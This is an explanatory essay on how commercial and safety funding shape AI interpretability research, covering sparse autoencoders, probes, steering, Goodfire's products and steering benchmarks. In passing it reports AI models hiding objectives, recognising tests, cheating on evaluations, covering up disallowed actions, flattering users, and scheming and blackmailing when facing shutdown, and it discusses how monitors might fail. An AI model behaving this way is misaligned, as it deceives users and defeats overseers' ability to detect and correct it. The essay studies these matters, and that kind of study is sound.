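# Commercial and safety motives in AI interpretability research

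## What is interpretability research, and who pays for it?

Interpretability research is the study of what happens inside an AI model between its input and its output. Most current models are neural networks, which are long chains of arithmetic with parameters set by automatic training. Engineers choose the architecture, the data and the training procedure, but they do not choose, and mostly do not know, the steps the finished model takes to reach an answer. Mechanistic interpretability tries to recover those steps by identifying the internal parts and computations that produce a network's behaviour, and "interpretability" below means this branch. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes it from two older lines of research: building models simple enough to read, and explaining why a model made one particular decision. By the paper's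 practical standard, someone understands a mechanism if they can use that knowledge to predict what the network will do, or for another practical end, such as controlling it better.

Safety concerns justified much of the field's early funding. A growing share now comes from investors and customers who want a return. The best-funded company in the field is Goodfire, a San Francisco startup that sells interpretability tools and research.

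### Activations, features, autoencoders and probes

When a model processes a sentence, each of its artificial neurons computes a number, called an activation. The blog Astral Codex Ten gives a toy example with only three neurons, whose activations average [0.8, 0, 0.35] over many texts about cats. These three numbers are the coordinates of a point, and the line from the origin to that point is a direction. If the activations lie close to that direction when the text is about cats, and rarely otherwise, the direction is a feature, meaning a pattern in the activations that represents a recognisable concept.

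Researchers first hoped to find one neuron per concept, but most neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things. A Goodfire researcher disputed that reading in October 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. The usual explanation for such neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a network holds more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a combination of them. Suppose that neurons 1 and 2 firing together mean cat, 1 and 3 mean chair, and 2 and 3 mean bread. Three neurons form only three pairs, so nothing is gained, but 512 neurons form 130,816 pairs and far more combinations of three or more. This works only if most concepts are inactive most of the time. If cat and chair are both active, all three neurons fire, which looks the same as cat and bread to an observer who sees only which neurons are firing.

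A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for undoing this packing. It is a small two-layer network that researchers train on the activations of the larger one. The first layer turns the activations into a long list of scores, nearly all of them zero. The second layer holds a dictionary with one direction for each score, and adds those directions together in proportion to their scores to rebuild the original activations. If x is the activations, dᵢ the directions and fᵢ the scores, a common training rule is to minimise

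‖x − Σ fᵢdᵢ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

where the first term is the rebuilding error, the second penalises the use of many or large scores, and λ sets the balance between them. With a dictionary of cat (1, 1, 0), chair (1, 0, 1) and bread (0, 1, 1), the activations (0.6, 0.6, 0) come out as about 0.6 of cat and nothing else. The training data carry no labels for cats. Afterwards a person, or another AI model, looks at the texts that raise a given score and gives it a name.

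Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, found more than 30 million features this way in Claude 3 Sonnet. Its co-founder Dario Amodei suspects in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. Rebuilding a model's activations from features also loses a good deal of information. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment that replaced some of GPT-4's activations with the output of an autoencoder that had 16 million dictionary entries. The altered model predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's computing power.

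With a probe, by contrast, the researcher chooses the concept first. The researcher collects activations from texts with and without some property, fits a simple classifier to them, and uses it to score new activations. For the cat direction above, new activations of [0.7, 0.1, 0.3] have a cosine similarity of 0.99, where 1 means an identical direction, while [0, 0.9, 0.1] scores 0.04. Anthropic built a probe for signs that a model has recognised it is being tested, and ran it during evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. According to Astral Codex Ten, the signal appeared 8 to 17% of the time. A probe can miss any form of the concept that its examples left out. It also detects a correlation, which may not be what causes the behaviour.

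Steering means changing a model's behaviour by altering its activations while it runs, without retraining it. Anthropic did this when it amplified a Golden Gate Bridge feature in a Claude model, which then brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

### The safety motive

Developers mostly judge a model by its behaviour, setting it tasks and checking its outputs. This catches incompetence and many ordinary mistakes, but it is much weaker against strategic deception, in which a model misleads people in pursuit of an aim. A model with a hidden objective, a goal it pursues without disclosing, could behave well in every test for as long as good behaviour served that goal. Amodei compares behavioural testing here to asking someone whether he is a terrorist, since the answer may be informative but nobody would rely on it. If researchers could read the activations well enough, they might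 see the contradiction between what a model outputs and what it represents internally. Amodei hopes for an eventual "brain scan" for models, and he gives Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027.

An easier way to study a model's reasoning has been to read its chain of thought, the working that many models write out before they answer. Booth, in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*, likens it to a maths student's scrap paper, and it can likewise leave things out. The chain of thought also seems to be becoming less informative. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey also points to real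 incidents, including cyber exploits against actual people and systems and attempts to cover up disallowed actions. Amodei, writing before these incidents, described the evidence for deception and power-seeking outside artificial experiments as thin. The incidents show a concrete need to investigate misbehaviour, but they do not establish that models have long-running hidden objectives. Booth attributes the year's best-known cases to models cheating for higher test scores.

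Evidence is mixed on whether interpretability can meet the need. In one Anthropic exercise, a "red team" planted a flaw in a model and several "blue teams" tried to find it. Multiple blue teams succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. But Open Philanthropy, a large philanthropic funder, acknowledged in its 2025 *Request for Proposals* that there were few cases in which interpretability outperformed black-box methods, which use only a model's inputs and outputs. A year later, the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences called probes the best current method for detecting deceptive behaviour, while noting that no universal detector exists. Schmidt Sciences defines deceptive behaviour broadly, including misleading confidence and agreeableness at the expense of truth, so a probe could detect many of these behaviours and still fail on a model with a hidden objective.

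### The commercial motive

A company that isn't thinking about hidden objectives may still want the same tools because its model makes things up. Deng (2024), in *Goodfire raises $7M seed*, cited a McKinsey survey in which 44% of business leaders reported at least one bad consequence of unintended model behaviour. Goodfire offered tools for finding and correcting faults inside the model, with less retraining and less trial and error with prompts. By February 2026 it was also selling monitoring and a new approach to training. In *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, Goodfire reports that it halved one language model's hallucinations (confident false statements) by using interpretability during training.

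Monitoring a model with a probe costs far less than running a second large model to read every output, because the probe reuses numbers that the model computes anyway. Businesses that cannot use opaque models at all also want interpretability. Amodei gives the example of mortgage assessment, where the law requires lenders to be able to explain decisions.

Interpretability can also be sold as a tool for scientific discovery. Some specialised models predict biological data better than human experts can, which suggests that they have learned patterns nobody has written down. Goodfire examined a model that the company Prima Mente had trained on epigenetic data (chemical marks that affect how genes are expressed), and says it found a new class of biomarkers for Alzheimer's disease. The customer gets knowledge about the world, and whether the model is honest hardly matters for that purpose.

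The two motives often appear in the same organisation, and sometimes in the same document. In his essay, Amodei chiefly urges people to understand dangerous systems in time, but he also says that Anthropic will try to use interpretability for a commercial advantage, and invites competitors who dislike this to invest in the field themselves. Goodfire describes its mission in terms of alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend. Much of the technology also serves both purposes. For example, a probe that recognises false statements could help both to improve a bank's chatbot and to catch a deceptive model.

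### Who pays, and for what

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general models, have their own interpretability teams and want help with the models they are building now. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Smith and seven colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes a pivot during 2025 away from ambitious reverse-engineering and towards solving safety problems directly. Lindsey describes a similar turn at Anthropic, towards work likely to matter within 18 months. Venture investors want their shares to rise in value. A partner at Lightspeed Venture Partners, which led Goodfire's first announced round, said the firm was backing it to lead a "critical layer of the AI stack". Customers want a particular model to work better or to yield a finding. Philanthropies want knowledge about risk. In 2026 Schmidt Sciences offered grants of $300,000 to $1 million for work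 on deceptive behaviour, and in 2025 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) expected to spend about $40 million across 21 areas of technical safety research, including interpretability. Governments can fund university research and public testing institutes, and have an interest in evidence that regulators could use. Amodei mainly asks them to require companies to disclose how they use interpretability to test models before release, though he thinks it is too early to make such tests compulsory.

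These categories of funder overlap. Anthropic runs its own interpretability team and also invests in interpretability startups. Eric Schmidt, who co-founded Schmidt Sciences, also invested in Goodfire's 2026 round. The type of funder is therefore a rough guide to motive, and it is safer to look at how the funding affects the research.

### Judging the effect of commercial money

A commercial motive can change which problems researchers choose, what standard of evidence they meet, what people use the tools for, and who controls those tools.

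The easiest difference to observe is in the choice of problems. Schmidt Sciences excludes projects on scientific applications, extracting knowledge from models and improving model reasoning, unless they also assess how the work bears on deceptive behaviour. Goodfire makes scientific discovery one of the two main parts of its platform. But Open Philanthropy, which has no product to sell, also included useful and realistic applications among its favourite topics, so an interest in practical results is not in itself a sign of commercial pressure.

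Schmidt Sciences wants evidence that interpretability methods beat alternatives with no access to a model's internals. Its *AI Interpretability* also describes a planned blinded contest in which blue teams must uncover deceptive behaviours that they do not know about in advance. By contrast, a customer whose model makes fewer errors has what it paid for, and has little reason to fund another experiment to test whether interpretability made the difference.

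The same interpretability tool can serve different purposes. A probe for cheating can alert a human reviewer or block an answer before the user sees it. It can also supply a training signal. A technique that Goodfire published in November 2026 penalises a model when the probe fires. This is an example of what Goodfire calls intentional design, the use of interpretability tools during training to choose what a model learns from its data.

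Control covers ownership, access and the right to publish. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported in November 2026 that OpenAI had looked at buying Goodfire after OpenAI's own AI had caused security breaches. Anthropic had already backed Goodfire. The purchase would give OpenAI, whose models outsiders want examined, control of a company that supplies tools for examining models.

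The effect of commercial money has to be judged against what would have happened without it, which is harder than comparing it with ideal safety research. Most of the venture capital would probably have gone to other startups rather than to safety grants. Goodfire's $150 million round in February 2026 was nearly four times what Open Philanthropy expected to spend on all 21 of its research areas, although a company may spread such a sum over years and spend much of it on things other than research. In terms of money alone, commercial investment therefore seems to add to the funding for interpretability research.

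Experienced interpretability researchers are scarce. Goodfire's chief scientist, Tom McGrath, previously founded the interpretability team at DeepMind. Other colleagues left startups and nonprofits or put academic careers on hold. Some of them might otherwise have studied deception and published the results, while others might never have entered the field. Any comparison of commercial and safety-motivated research depends heavily on what they would have done instead, which is mostly guesswork.

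Interpretability research would still be partly commercial without venture capital. Anthropic and Google DeepMind are also businesses, and Anthropic found its 30 million features in a model that it sold. The relevant baseline for a startup such as Goodfire is a mix of philanthropy, public science and research inside the frontier developers, including whatever secrecy and product pressure those developers would have brought anyway.

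## Why do founders say that selling interpretability makes AI safer?

In August 2024 Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, explained on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution why the founders had set up a company rather than a nonprofit. He said that interpretability research on large models needs a lot of computing power, which venture capital could pay for, and that the founders thought the research would go better if they had to make something people would buy. Goodfire is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside shareholders' financial interests. The podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, disclosed that he had made a very small investment in Goodfire.

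Founders and sympathetic executives have also argued that customers and safety researchers face the same problem, that developers more readily adopt safety tools that improve their products, and that a separate company can study many developers' models. These arguments rest on different premises, so a reader can accept one and reject the others.

### Customers and safety researchers face the same problem

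Eric Ho, Goodfire's chief executive, made this argument in the company's *On Optimism for Interpretability* in July 2025. His main example is an April 2025 update that made ChatGPT flatter users excessively, urge them towards impulsive actions and reinforce their negative emotions. OpenAI had tested the update, but the problem only became clear from users' reports after release. Ho adds that xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler" after an update, and that Anthropic found Claude scheming and blackmailing when it faced shutdown. The ChatGPT and Grok failures were embarrassing faults in products on sale, while Claude's behaviour is closer to what safety researchers fear most. Ho thinks all three happened because developers change a model by training it on new data and can't see what else the training has changed.

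If he is right, the same tools would help with each of these failures. Ho compares them to debuggers for ordinary software. When a program crashes, the programmer can see which part failed, but the developer of a misbehaving model can only retrain it on different data and hope the problem goes away. Ho wants to trace bad behaviour to particular parts of the model and to the training data responsible. He also wants "model diffing", which compares a model's internals before and after an update to find changes that nobody thought to look for. Some of OpenAI's testers felt before the release that the model was "off", and Ho suggests that better tools might have let them identify the specific problem.

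OpenAI released the update despite its testers' unease, which weakens the example, because a missing tool may not have been the main problem. Ho himself gave another reason for doubt in *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, an interview with partners at the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital. Asked why OpenAI had found it hard to remove the flattery, he said that users "kind of want sycophancy" and that training on users' preferences tends to produce it. A developer who understood the model perfectly might therefore keep some of the flattery because customers like it.

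In the same interview, Ho describes an experiment in which Owain Evans's research group trained a model further on insecure code, and the model began to praise Hitler and talk about enslaving humanity. A business that adapts a model to its own code could in principle get a similar result. But Labenz, who had a small part in the project, said in the March 2026 episode of The Cognitive Revolution, *Don't Fight Backprop*, that the altered models also became much worse in general and that probably nobody would deploy them widely. A customer would reject such a model for doing its job badly, whatever its values, but would not have that reason to reject a model that works well while concealing an objective.

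Transformer's *How profits can drive AI safety*, which supports safety startups, argues that safety must become part of the AI economy, but concedes that purely profit-driven solutions are unlikely to address some of the gravest dangers, including existential threats from misaligned systems.

### Customers test whether the methods work

Interpretability researchers have struggled to measure their own progress. One common measure, which Ho described to Sequoia, is the share of a network's activity that researchers can rebuild from the features they have found. A high score doesn't guarantee that the features are useful. In Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (February 2026), Tom McGrath complains that most proposed benchmarks "tend to measure proxies" with no clear connection to outcomes that matter, or require abilities that seem far off. He would rather ask whether interpretability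 tools can make training produce the desired model, which is the aim of intentional design.

A university laboratory could also measure progress toward this target, without a paying customer, by counting a model's false statements before and after training. The founders made their case for customers in interviews. McGrath told The Cognitive Revolution in 2024 that some methods make for a good paper but work badly when somebody tries to use them, and that "contact with reality" would show Goodfire where it needed more research. In the March 2026 episode, Balsam said that a company finds out whether its techniques work by going to market. By then Goodfire's deals started at seven figures, with clients in life sciences, financial services and government. A client paying that much has good reason to check whether its model improved.

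Balsam also pointed out that Goodfire sells monitoring, so it would destroy part of its own business if its training methods made models harder to monitor. This incentive is real, but it depends on somebody noticing that the monitoring has failed. If a monitor for hallucinations stops working, customers will eventually find false statements in the output, but a monitor for strategic deception could stop working without any visible sign, and customers might keep paying for it.

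Researchers can also get honest feedback without customers. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind recommend "proxy tasks", experiments that track progress towards a safety goal and stop researchers from fooling themselves. Examples include finding the hidden goal of a "model organism", a model deliberately given a flaw for study, and predicting which changes to a prompt will stop an unwanted behaviour. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind argues in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that researchers find it very easy to fool themselves without an objective task, which is much the same reason McGrath gives for intentional design. Nanda adds that a true finding may still be useless, so the task has to stand in for something that matters, such as stopping future models from thinking that they are being tested. He denies that this makes all his work applied research.

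The founders make a good point that an outside check is needed. But a planted hidden goal is closer to what safety researchers want to detect than most faults a customer would report, and a philanthropy can pay for the experiment.

Commercial feedback may also stay inside the company. McGrath said in March 2026 that Goodfire was more guarded about publishing its work on intentional design than he was comfortable with as a scientist. He gave commercial reasons and a safety reason: if the work turned out to be dangerous, Goodfire would not want to have published everything except the last step. These reasons may be sound, but other researchers can't learn from unpublished results.

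### Studying large models costs money

*Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* (February 2026), Goodfire's account of one engineering project, gives an idea of the expense. Anthropic's influential 2023 work on sparse autoencoders used a model with one layer and 512 neurons. Goodfire wanted to apply the method to Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi is an open-weight model, meaning its developer has published the parameters, so outsiders can inspect and alter its internals.

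To train an autoencoder, researchers first run text through the model and save the activations. For small models, tens of millions of tokens (words or pieces of words) can be enough. Goodfire judged that Kimi needed billions, and collected activations for 3 billion, about half the length of English Wikipedia. The activations from one layer took about 33 terabytes after compression, or roughly 11 kilobytes per token.

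At 100 tokens per second, Goodfire's figure for a naive approach, the job would have taken about a year. Its engineers modified SGLang, an open-source program for running large models efficiently. SGLang is fast partly because it cuts up long texts, processes pieces of unrelated texts together and divides the model among several graphics processors (GPUs). This makes it hard to tell which activation belongs to which word. Goodfire's version records which text and position each activation came from. It also copies the activations into a spare area of GPU memory, so the model can keep running while another process moves them to disk. The engineers used only existing text, because a model can process many tokens at once but has to generate them one at a time.

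Each eight-GPU machine processed 14,000 tokens per second, and ten machines could finish the job in about six hours. Goodfire then trained an autoencoder on the results and used its features to steer Kimi's chain of thought as the model wrote it.

The computing for this run probably cost little. Ten machines with eight GPUs each, running for six hours, use 480 GPU-hours, which would cost $4,800 even at $10 per GPU-hour. That is a small part of one of Schmidt Sciences' grants. The main costs are more likely to be repeated runs and the salaries of engineers who can modify such software. Saving activations from 60 layers instead of one would take nearly 2,000 terabytes. McGrath said in 2024 that running the language model accounts for the vast majority of the cost of training an autoencoder, so Goodfire stores the activations and can try 10 or 100 versions of the autoencoder on the same data.

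Private investment would matter more if safety work came to need much more computing. In *The case for AGI safety products*, Marius Hobbhahn expects that it will be possible to spend $10 million to $100 million on computing for automated safety work in 2026 or 2027, for example on systems that attack models to find their weaknesses. Few philanthropic programmes could fund many projects of that size. Hobbhahn has a stake in the argument because he runs Apollo Research, a safety organisation that has begun to sell tools for monitoring AI agents.

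But shared infrastructure could also come from sources other than private investors. Balsam praised the National Deep Inference Fabric, a project that gives researchers around the world access to large models for interpretability work, and said its software had been extremely useful to Goodfire. A larger public facility like this could meet some of the same need without investors who expect a return.

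### Developers use tools that improve the product

Amodei worried that very powerful AI might arrive before interpretability was ready. In April 2025, he was willing to bet that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced models within five to ten years, but he thought AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. He therefore wanted other developers to put more resources into interpretability quickly, and he mentioned Anthropic's commercial plans partly to spur them on. He hoped those plans would give Anthropic a "unique advantage", especially in industries that place a high value on explanations of decisions.

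Amodei observes that businesses do not use AI in many high-stakes financial and safety-critical applications, because a few mistakes could do great harm and nobody can fully set limits on the model's behaviour. Better interpretability could help limit the possible errors and so open these markets to AI. Balsam faced a similar obstacle at RippleMatch, the recruiting company where he and Ho worked before Goodfire. RippleMatch could not guarantee that large language models were unbiased, which made it practically impossible to use them for some tasks.

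Founders who make this argument assume that a developer under competitive pressure may skip a safety measure that only costs money, but will use one that also wins customers. This is plausible, but Amodei's examples of markets closed to opaque models don't show that developers have adopted interpretability to enter them.

Amodei calls the advantage unique, but it stays unique only while competitors lack it, so a company that profits from a method has a reason to keep it secret. If competitors respond by investing too, as Amodei hopes, total research could increase, but several companies might develop the same methods in secret, and those methods would spread more slowly than a shared safety tool.

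The market may also fail to reward accurate explanations. A mortgage lender needs an explanation that satisfies the law, so one that sounds reasonable but doesn't match how the model reached its decision might sell just as well as an accurate one, unless the regulator can tell the difference. And because the lender's demand comes from a legal requirement, the example supports regulation at least as much as it supports leaving safety to the market.

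### A separate company can study many models

Ho told Sequoia Capital that interpretability researchers inside an AI developer usually work on that developer's own models. Goodfire works with many partners on language, image, video and genomics models with different architectures, and can compare its findings. Ho believes the field needs this third-party perspective and says it is one reason researchers have joined the company.

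The scientific basis for the comparison is universality, the hypothesis that different neural networks develop similar internal mechanisms. For example, Ho says that vision models contain circuits very like those in the human visual cortex. If universality holds widely, work on one model will make the next easier to understand, and a company that studies many models may notice patterns that a single developer would miss. Ho also thinks Goodfire could help audit open-weight models for biases and other problems. By the time of the interview, the company had used autoencoders on R1, a 671-billion-parameter model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

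R1 and Kimi are open-weight models, so Goodfire didn't need their developers' permission to study them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the parameters of their strongest models private. An outside company can study those parameters only if the developer agrees, and the developer can decide what the company sees and publishes. Independent researchers therefore have the least access to the strongest models, where independent study is most needed. A company that depends on developers for access or income may also hesitate to publish findings that embarrass them. Anthropic is already a shareholder in Goodfire, and Ho thinks that investment was Anthropic's first in another company.

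Independence from AI developers does not require a profit motive either. Universities, nonprofits and government institutes can also compare models from several developers. Ho's argument is a good reason to have interpretability researchers outside the large AI companies, but it does little to show whether they should sell anything.

### The wider debate over for-profit safety work

People who work on AI safety have the same dispute about the field as a whole. *Why AI Safety should be for-profit?* (Nitish Singla, 2026), posted on the forum LessWrong in April, collects many of the arguments on both sides. Singla mainly argues that companies act on safety when lawsuits, fines and nervous investors make unsafe products expensive. He compares AI safety to cybersecurity, where costly breaches created a large market for firms such as CrowdStrike.

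As evidence, Singla describes cases in which companies acted only under pressure. In late December 2025, Grok began producing sexualised images of real people without their consent, and within nine days it had made 1.8 million such images of women. xAI restricted the feature after California's attorney general opened an investigation. Character.AI, a chatbot company, announced new safety features after families sued it over young people's suicides. These cases support Singla's view of what makes companies act, but in each the pressure was legal and came after the harm. Singla does expect AI policy to create much of the demand for safety. But a model with a hidden objective may have no victims who could sue until it has already done serious damage.

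The same essay argues that nonprofits are fragile. The FTX Future Fund granted about $32 million to AI safety projects in six months before it collapsed in 2022. Successful founders can put their own money and influence back into safety. Singla also quotes Dave Orr, who thinks nonprofits easily end up doing work that sounds good to funders but has no effect on the world. BlueDot Impact's *AI safety needs startups* adds that most AI deployment happens outside the leading developers, and that a startup in the supply chain can deliver safety features directly to users.

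Kat Woods, whom Singla quotes for the opposing view, thinks that for-profit companies distort people's incentives far more than nonprofits do, because customers usually want immediate improvements to their own lives. Moving quickly then doesn't help, because the company may be working toward the wrong goal. Critics also point to OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit committed to safety, created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019, and by 2024 had removed the word "safely" from the mission statement in its tax filing. BlueDot Impact replies that there are too few examples to establish a pattern. It considers Anthropic the strongest example, because the company was founded for safety and now clearly accelerates AI development, but notes that Anthropic has also used its position to argue for limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance.

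Hobbhahn argues more narrowly for products where improvements for the customer also make the most advanced models safer, and warns that a company can get "pulled sideways" towards short-term profit. He compares safety research to solar power, which belonged in universities while the obstacles were scientific and in companies once the obstacles were manufacturing and adoption. He thinks some areas of AI safety have reached the stage where market feedback is at least as useful as traditional research. He includes Goodfire among his examples, but he considers monitoring AI agents, not interpretability, the most obvious case.

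There was already doubt in 2023 about whether interpretability was ready to sell. That year, an independent researcher described on a forum three months of trying to turn it into a for-profit service. A venture capital firm and the startup programme Y Combinator both replied that the ideas weren't far enough along. The researcher mainly worried that the methods weren't ready. Interpreting a one-layer network that only sorted inputs into two classes had taken 24 days of concentrated work, and a one-layer language model was proving harder. The researcher was also unsure who would pay, since a person who gets a bad answer from a language model can often run it again, and thought the ideal customer might not exist until an AI model did something really bad.

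Goodfire's contracts suggest that the researcher was too pessimistic about demand. The technical doubt is harder to dismiss, because the researcher wanted to understand whole models and Goodfire sells methods that rely on partial understanding. McGrath argues that partial understanding is enough to make progress, since current tools can already detect and shape broad traits such as caution or verbosity. Ho acknowledged in his interview with Sequoia that Goodfire could not yet make precise edits to a model without side effects, though he predicted that researchers would "figure it all out" in 2028. Customers can check whether a tool fixed a particular fault, but they can't tell how much of the model is still not understood. In terms of Hobbhahn's comparison, companies have begun to sell interpretability before much of the science is finished.

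## Is steering a safety tool or a product feature?

Steering is the interpretability method that looks most like a product. A customer asks for a trait, such as a warmer tone, and an engineer alters the model's activations until the trait appears. Safety researchers use the same operation to find out whether a model behaves well only because it has recognised a test. Eric Ho admitted that Goodfire could not yet edit a model precisely without side effects, a limitation that matters for both uses.

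### How steering works

A language model is a stack of layers, and each layer passes a list of activations to the next. To steer it, an engineer chooses a layer, finds a direction v for the concept, and replaces the activations h at that layer with

h + αv

where α sets the strength. A negative α suppresses the concept. The model's parameters stay as they were, so setting α to zero restores the original model.

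One way to find v is by difference of means. The engineer averages the activations from texts that show the concept, does the same for texts that don't, and subtracts one average from the other. Another way is to use a feature's direction from a sparse autoencoder's dictionary. Anthropic's method fixes that feature's score at a chosen value, rebuilds the activations from the dictionary, and adds back whatever the autoencoder failed to rebuild, so that the model doesn't lose that information.

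Suppose a model has only three neurons in the chosen layer. Their activations average (0.9, 0.2, 0.5) over polite replies and (0.3, 0.2, −0.3) over blunt ones, so the difference v is (0.6, 0, 0.8), which has length 1. A customer asks about a refund, and the activations are (0.1, 0.7, 0.2), where the 0.7 indicates that the question is about a refund. Adding αv changes them to (0.7, 0.7, 1.0) when α = 1 and (6.1, 0.7, 8.2) when α = 10. The refund number is still 0.7, but most language models rescale their activations before using them. If the model scales the vector back to its original length, the refund number falls to 0.37 at α = 1 and to 0.05 at α = 10. At α = 10, the reply will be extremely polite but may not address the refund.

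Weak steering can have side effects too. If the direction (0, 0.6, 0.8) represents agreeing with the customer, each unit of α also raises agreement by 0.64, because the two directions overlap. The politer model is then more likely to agree that it owes the customer money. Superposition makes some overlap unavoidable, since a network with more concepts than neurons can't represent every concept with a direction at right angles to all the others.

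### From a bridge to a discontinued interface

For 24 hours in May 2024, Anthropic let the public use a version of Claude that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge. The company's announcement, *Golden Gate Claude* (2024), calls the model a research demo, although the company filed it under "Product". The model had little practical use, but it showed the public that changing one internal feature changed what the model wrote.

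Goodfire tried to turn steering into a paid product. In November 2024 it published *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering*, which argues that developers can't see inside finished models or properly debug them, and that editing features can be much more powerful than using only prompting or fine-tuning (training a finished model further on chosen examples). A month later the company released Ember, which it described as the first hosted interface for mechanistic interpretability. Customers' software could send requests to a model on Goodfire's servers, such as the open-weight Llama 3.3 70B. According to Goodfire's *Quickstart*, customers could search for features, edit them to make variants of the model, save the variants, and check which features were active in their own data.

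Ember had commercial and safety users from the start, including Rakuten, a large Japanese internet company, and the safety group Apollo Research. Goodfire presented it as a way to speed up alignment research. To prevent misuse, Goodfire removed features connected with dangerous content and malicious behaviour, and its *Our Approach to Safety* invited safety researchers who wanted to study those features to apply for access. The precaution was sensible, but it left the ordinary product without some of the features that someone investigating misbehaviour would most want to see.

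In a talk at the AI Engineer World's Fair in 2025, Goodfire's Mark Bissell used Ember to inspect a Llama model that had revealed something confidential, and then steered it away from doing so. AI Engineer describes the result as narrow, because the demonstration fixed one failure and the guarantees that programmers expect from ordinary software were still an aspiration. In February 2026, Bissell and his colleague Myra Deng steered Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model, live on the podcast Latent Space. *AI Podcast Roundup* (2026), a summary of that week's episodes, says that they switched on a feature for Gen-Z slang and that the model could still use its tools.

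Goodfire deprecated Ember's interface that same month, along with its public autoencoder demo. API Evangelist's *Goodfire*, an entry in a directory of software interfaces, reports that the company is moving the work into Silico, a broader platform for language models, life sciences and robotics. Goodfire was also promoting intentional design by then, so the change looks like a shift in strategy and doesn't prove that nobody wanted to buy steering. Researchers can still run part of Ember themselves, because Goodfire published its autoencoders for two Llama models in January 2025.

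### Steering against prompting

A customer who wants politer replies can write "be polite" in the prompt. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested whether steering works better than prompting. They used Google's open-weight models Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, and 500 concepts taken from the labels of autoencoder features. For each concept, a language model wrote 144 training examples, half of which showed the concept. The researchers gave the Gemma models ten everyday instructions per concept and tried 14 steering strengths, using half of the instructions to choose the best strength and the other half to score it. For the prompting method, a language model wrote a short text telling Gemma to include the concept, and the researchers put this text before each instruction.

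Another language model graded every reply from 0 to 2 on whether it expressed the concept, whether it responded to the instruction and whether it was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades, so one low grade pulls it down sharply. A fluent reply that responds to the instruction but never expresses the concept scores 0. Wu and colleagues also tested how well most of the methods could recognise a concept in text. They measured the chance that a method ranks a text with the concept above one without it, where guessing scores 0.5.

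| Method | Steering (0–2) | Recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| Fine-tuning, best of three kinds | 0.741 | not tested |
| LoRA, a cheap and common kind of fine-tuning | 0.615 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference of means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

Prompting easily outperformed the other methods, and its lead was much larger on the bigger model. The probe was among the best methods at recognising a concept but among the worst at producing it, so a direction that reveals what a model is processing may be a poor way to control the model.

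Several papers in 2026 revised these results, mostly in steering's favour. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, suspected that the autoencoder features had bad labels, since another language model had written them. They relabelled features using posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag their posts by topic. A feature that was active mainly in posts tagged "baseball" got that label. Steering with the best-matched features came close to the score that Wu and colleagues had reported for LoRA. But the tags were also simpler concepts than the old labels, and prompting improved with them too and stayed ahead. Jørgensen and Hansen think the comparison can seem unfair because developers train models to follow prompts, though a customer has no reason to care about that.

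Prompting works well, so Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, measured how a prompt changes a model's activations and trained a steering method to imitate the change. Their method sets the steering strength separately for each token, whereas ordinary steering applies the same strength to every token. The method compared well with prompting on AxBench, but prompting was still better at complex instructions.

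By October 2026 the best steering methods could therefore beat prompting on AxBench's own score. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 methods on the same two Gemma models for side effects on knowledge, mathematics, social bias, truthfulness and resistance to harmful requests, among other things. Heyman and Vandeputte's method raised the concept grade on the larger model by 1.30 points out of 2, but it worsened the side-effect measures by an average of about 12% of their range. No steering method expressed the concept more strongly than the better of two prompting methods without also doing more damage. The average gives eleven measures equal weight, but a customer who wants a very strong persona and doesn't need mathematics could reasonably accept the damage. Steering also lets an engineer adjust the concept's strength smoothly, which is hard to do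 with a prompt.

### What steering damages

Most of this evidence comes from small models. *Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026) tested Goodfire's Auto Steer on models of 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Auto Steer took a request in plain language, generated contrasting examples, and chose which features to change and by how much. The researchers asked for 14 behaviours, such as humour, empathy and a misleading style, while the models answered 171 multiple-choice questions from 57 academic subjects.

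On the smaller model, accuracy was 66% with prompting and 46% with Auto Steer. On the larger model, it was 87% and 73%. Steering the smaller model to be "educational" cut its accuracy to 25%, about the same as guessing on four-option questions. Part of the loss came from replies that never gave an answer in the required form, which the experimenters counted as wrong.

Prompts asking for the same behaviours, such as telling jokes, didn't hurt accuracy on the exam, but they also didn't change the larger model's behaviour much. Its behaviour grade, on a scale of about 5 points, was 3.09 with no request, 3.11 with a prompt and 3.57 with Auto Steer. Prompting may have preserved accuracy partly because it had so little effect. Sprejer and colleagues tested only the strength that Auto Steer chose, so a weaker setting might still balance behaviour and accuracy better. Yang and colleagues varied the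 strength and found that stronger effects generally came with more damage.

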